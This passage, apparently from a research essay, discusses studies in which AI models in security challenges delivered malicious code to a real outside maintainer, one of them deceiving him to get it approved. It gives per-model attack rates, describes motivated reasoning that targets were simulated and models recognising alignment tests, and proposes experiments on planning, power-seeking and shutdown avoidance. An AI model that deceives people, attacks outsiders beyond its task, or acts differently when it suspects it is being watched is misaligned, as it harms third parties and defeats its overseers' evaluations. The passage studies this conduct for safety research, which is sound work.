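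The attack looks a lot like working backwards from a goal. The agent's goal was to get the data. A way in would help, the malicious code might provide one, and the code needed the maintainer's approval, which the agent tried to get by deceiving the maintainer. But we can't tell from one run whether the model reasoned this way or why it ignored the harm.

### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to find out. Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once, so the model periodically gets a summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped the original run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited its summary, and let it continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced all the results of the model's actions.

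The researchers made as many as 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Yet about four edits were enough for it to usually answer correctly when the researchers separately asked whether attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because its reasoning showed more suspicion that this was a test of its alignment.

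The researchers then added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it stopped in 22 of 25 samples. Evidence of harm had made no difference. This suggests that unclear limits on the task explain some of the behaviour, although they can't explain the other three samples, in which it attacked anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated challenges and ran eight models on them to see whether the incident was a fluke. Each challenge named an in-scope target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its written reasoning.

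| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

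Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 attacked, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring, since it held back mostly because it didn't expect the attack to work. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit, so it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs on the challenges that the results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it believed they were real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, so their low rates may partly reflect recognising the test rather than better values.

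### Planning, imitation or persistence

These results give some evidence of planning. The attack takes several stages, and the early ones, such as creating a fake identity, are useless unless the later ones succeed. When Mythos 5 gave up, it was mostly because it saw that some step wouldn't work. We would expect this behavior from a planner that cared about the data and gave little weight to the maintainer.

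But imitation could produce much of the same behaviour. People have written a lot about how attackers break into systems, including what they do when one route fails. A model trained on this writing could follow a familiar pattern of attack, and detect familiar obstacles, without comparing the consequences of many possible plans.

Persistence is another possibility. The replays began with the attack already under way, and the 100 challenges began after earlier attempts had failed. Both therefore show what a model does deep into a difficult task, which may differ from what it would do at the start.

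Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasoning that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human who used such assistants would have the same file. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. If the reasoning had been careless but unbiased, some of the errors should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

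They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive is to finish the assigned task. That fits what Soares predicted about systems that treat whatever stands in their way as one more obstacle. It also fits the simpler idea that training rewarded finished tasks and so strengthened whatever reasoning let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they lack information about how the developers trained the models. Also, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

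Mistaken instructions can also produce serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. These cases are weaker evidence that a model will knowingly harm outsiders, since the models had been given good reason to think there were no outsiders to harm.

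In all of these security tests, gaining access was a way to complete a particular challenge. The tests support the claim that a system with a hard task may seek access and influence that nobody offered it. They don't show that the system would try to keep them once it had the data, or that it would seek more than the task required.

### Changing the task length and the value of power

The o3 experiments varied what a model believed about its grader, and the AISI replays varied the information a model had about its target. To distinguish planning from persistence, researchers would need to vary how much of the task is left.

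In the earlier interruption example, a precaution against shutdown was worthwhile only if a project had at least six steps left. A model that plans should therefore be more likely to take such a precaution when more steps remain, whereas one that simply persists should be influenced more by the work it has already done. To test this, researchers could keep the model's history and the risk of interruption per step the same, and change only whether 5, 50 or 500 steps remain. If the model tried to avoid interruption more often when more steps remained, that would be good evidence of planning.

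In the AISI investigation, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated as it got further into the task, although the evidence didn't support that claim. This hints that the effort a model has already spent on a task may matter. It looks more like persistence than foresight, but the finding concerns what the model said about the maintainer, not how often it attacked.

Researchers could also remove the benefit of gaining power. In a security challenge, they could make it clear to the model that access to the outside project would no longer help it get the data, while leaving the attack just as easy. A model that plans attacks only to get the data should then stop attacking, but a model following a habit might attack anyway. In the 100 challenges, models did give up when practical barriers made an attack look unworkable. This is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the two explanations,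 because a barrier makes an attack harder as well as less useful.

Shutdown experiments need a similar comparison. Before their special training, the two small models that Cullen and colleagues tested gave something up for a better chance of a late shutdown roughly half the time, much as a model choosing at random would, so their averages alone are little evidence of any interest in survival. A more informative experiment would test whether a model gives up more when the extra time is more useful for its task, and stops doing so when the time is useless.

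Any such comparison will be harder if the model suspects it is being tested. It may then behave well in every version, whatever the length of the task or the value of power, and the researchers will learn little about what it would do in actual use.
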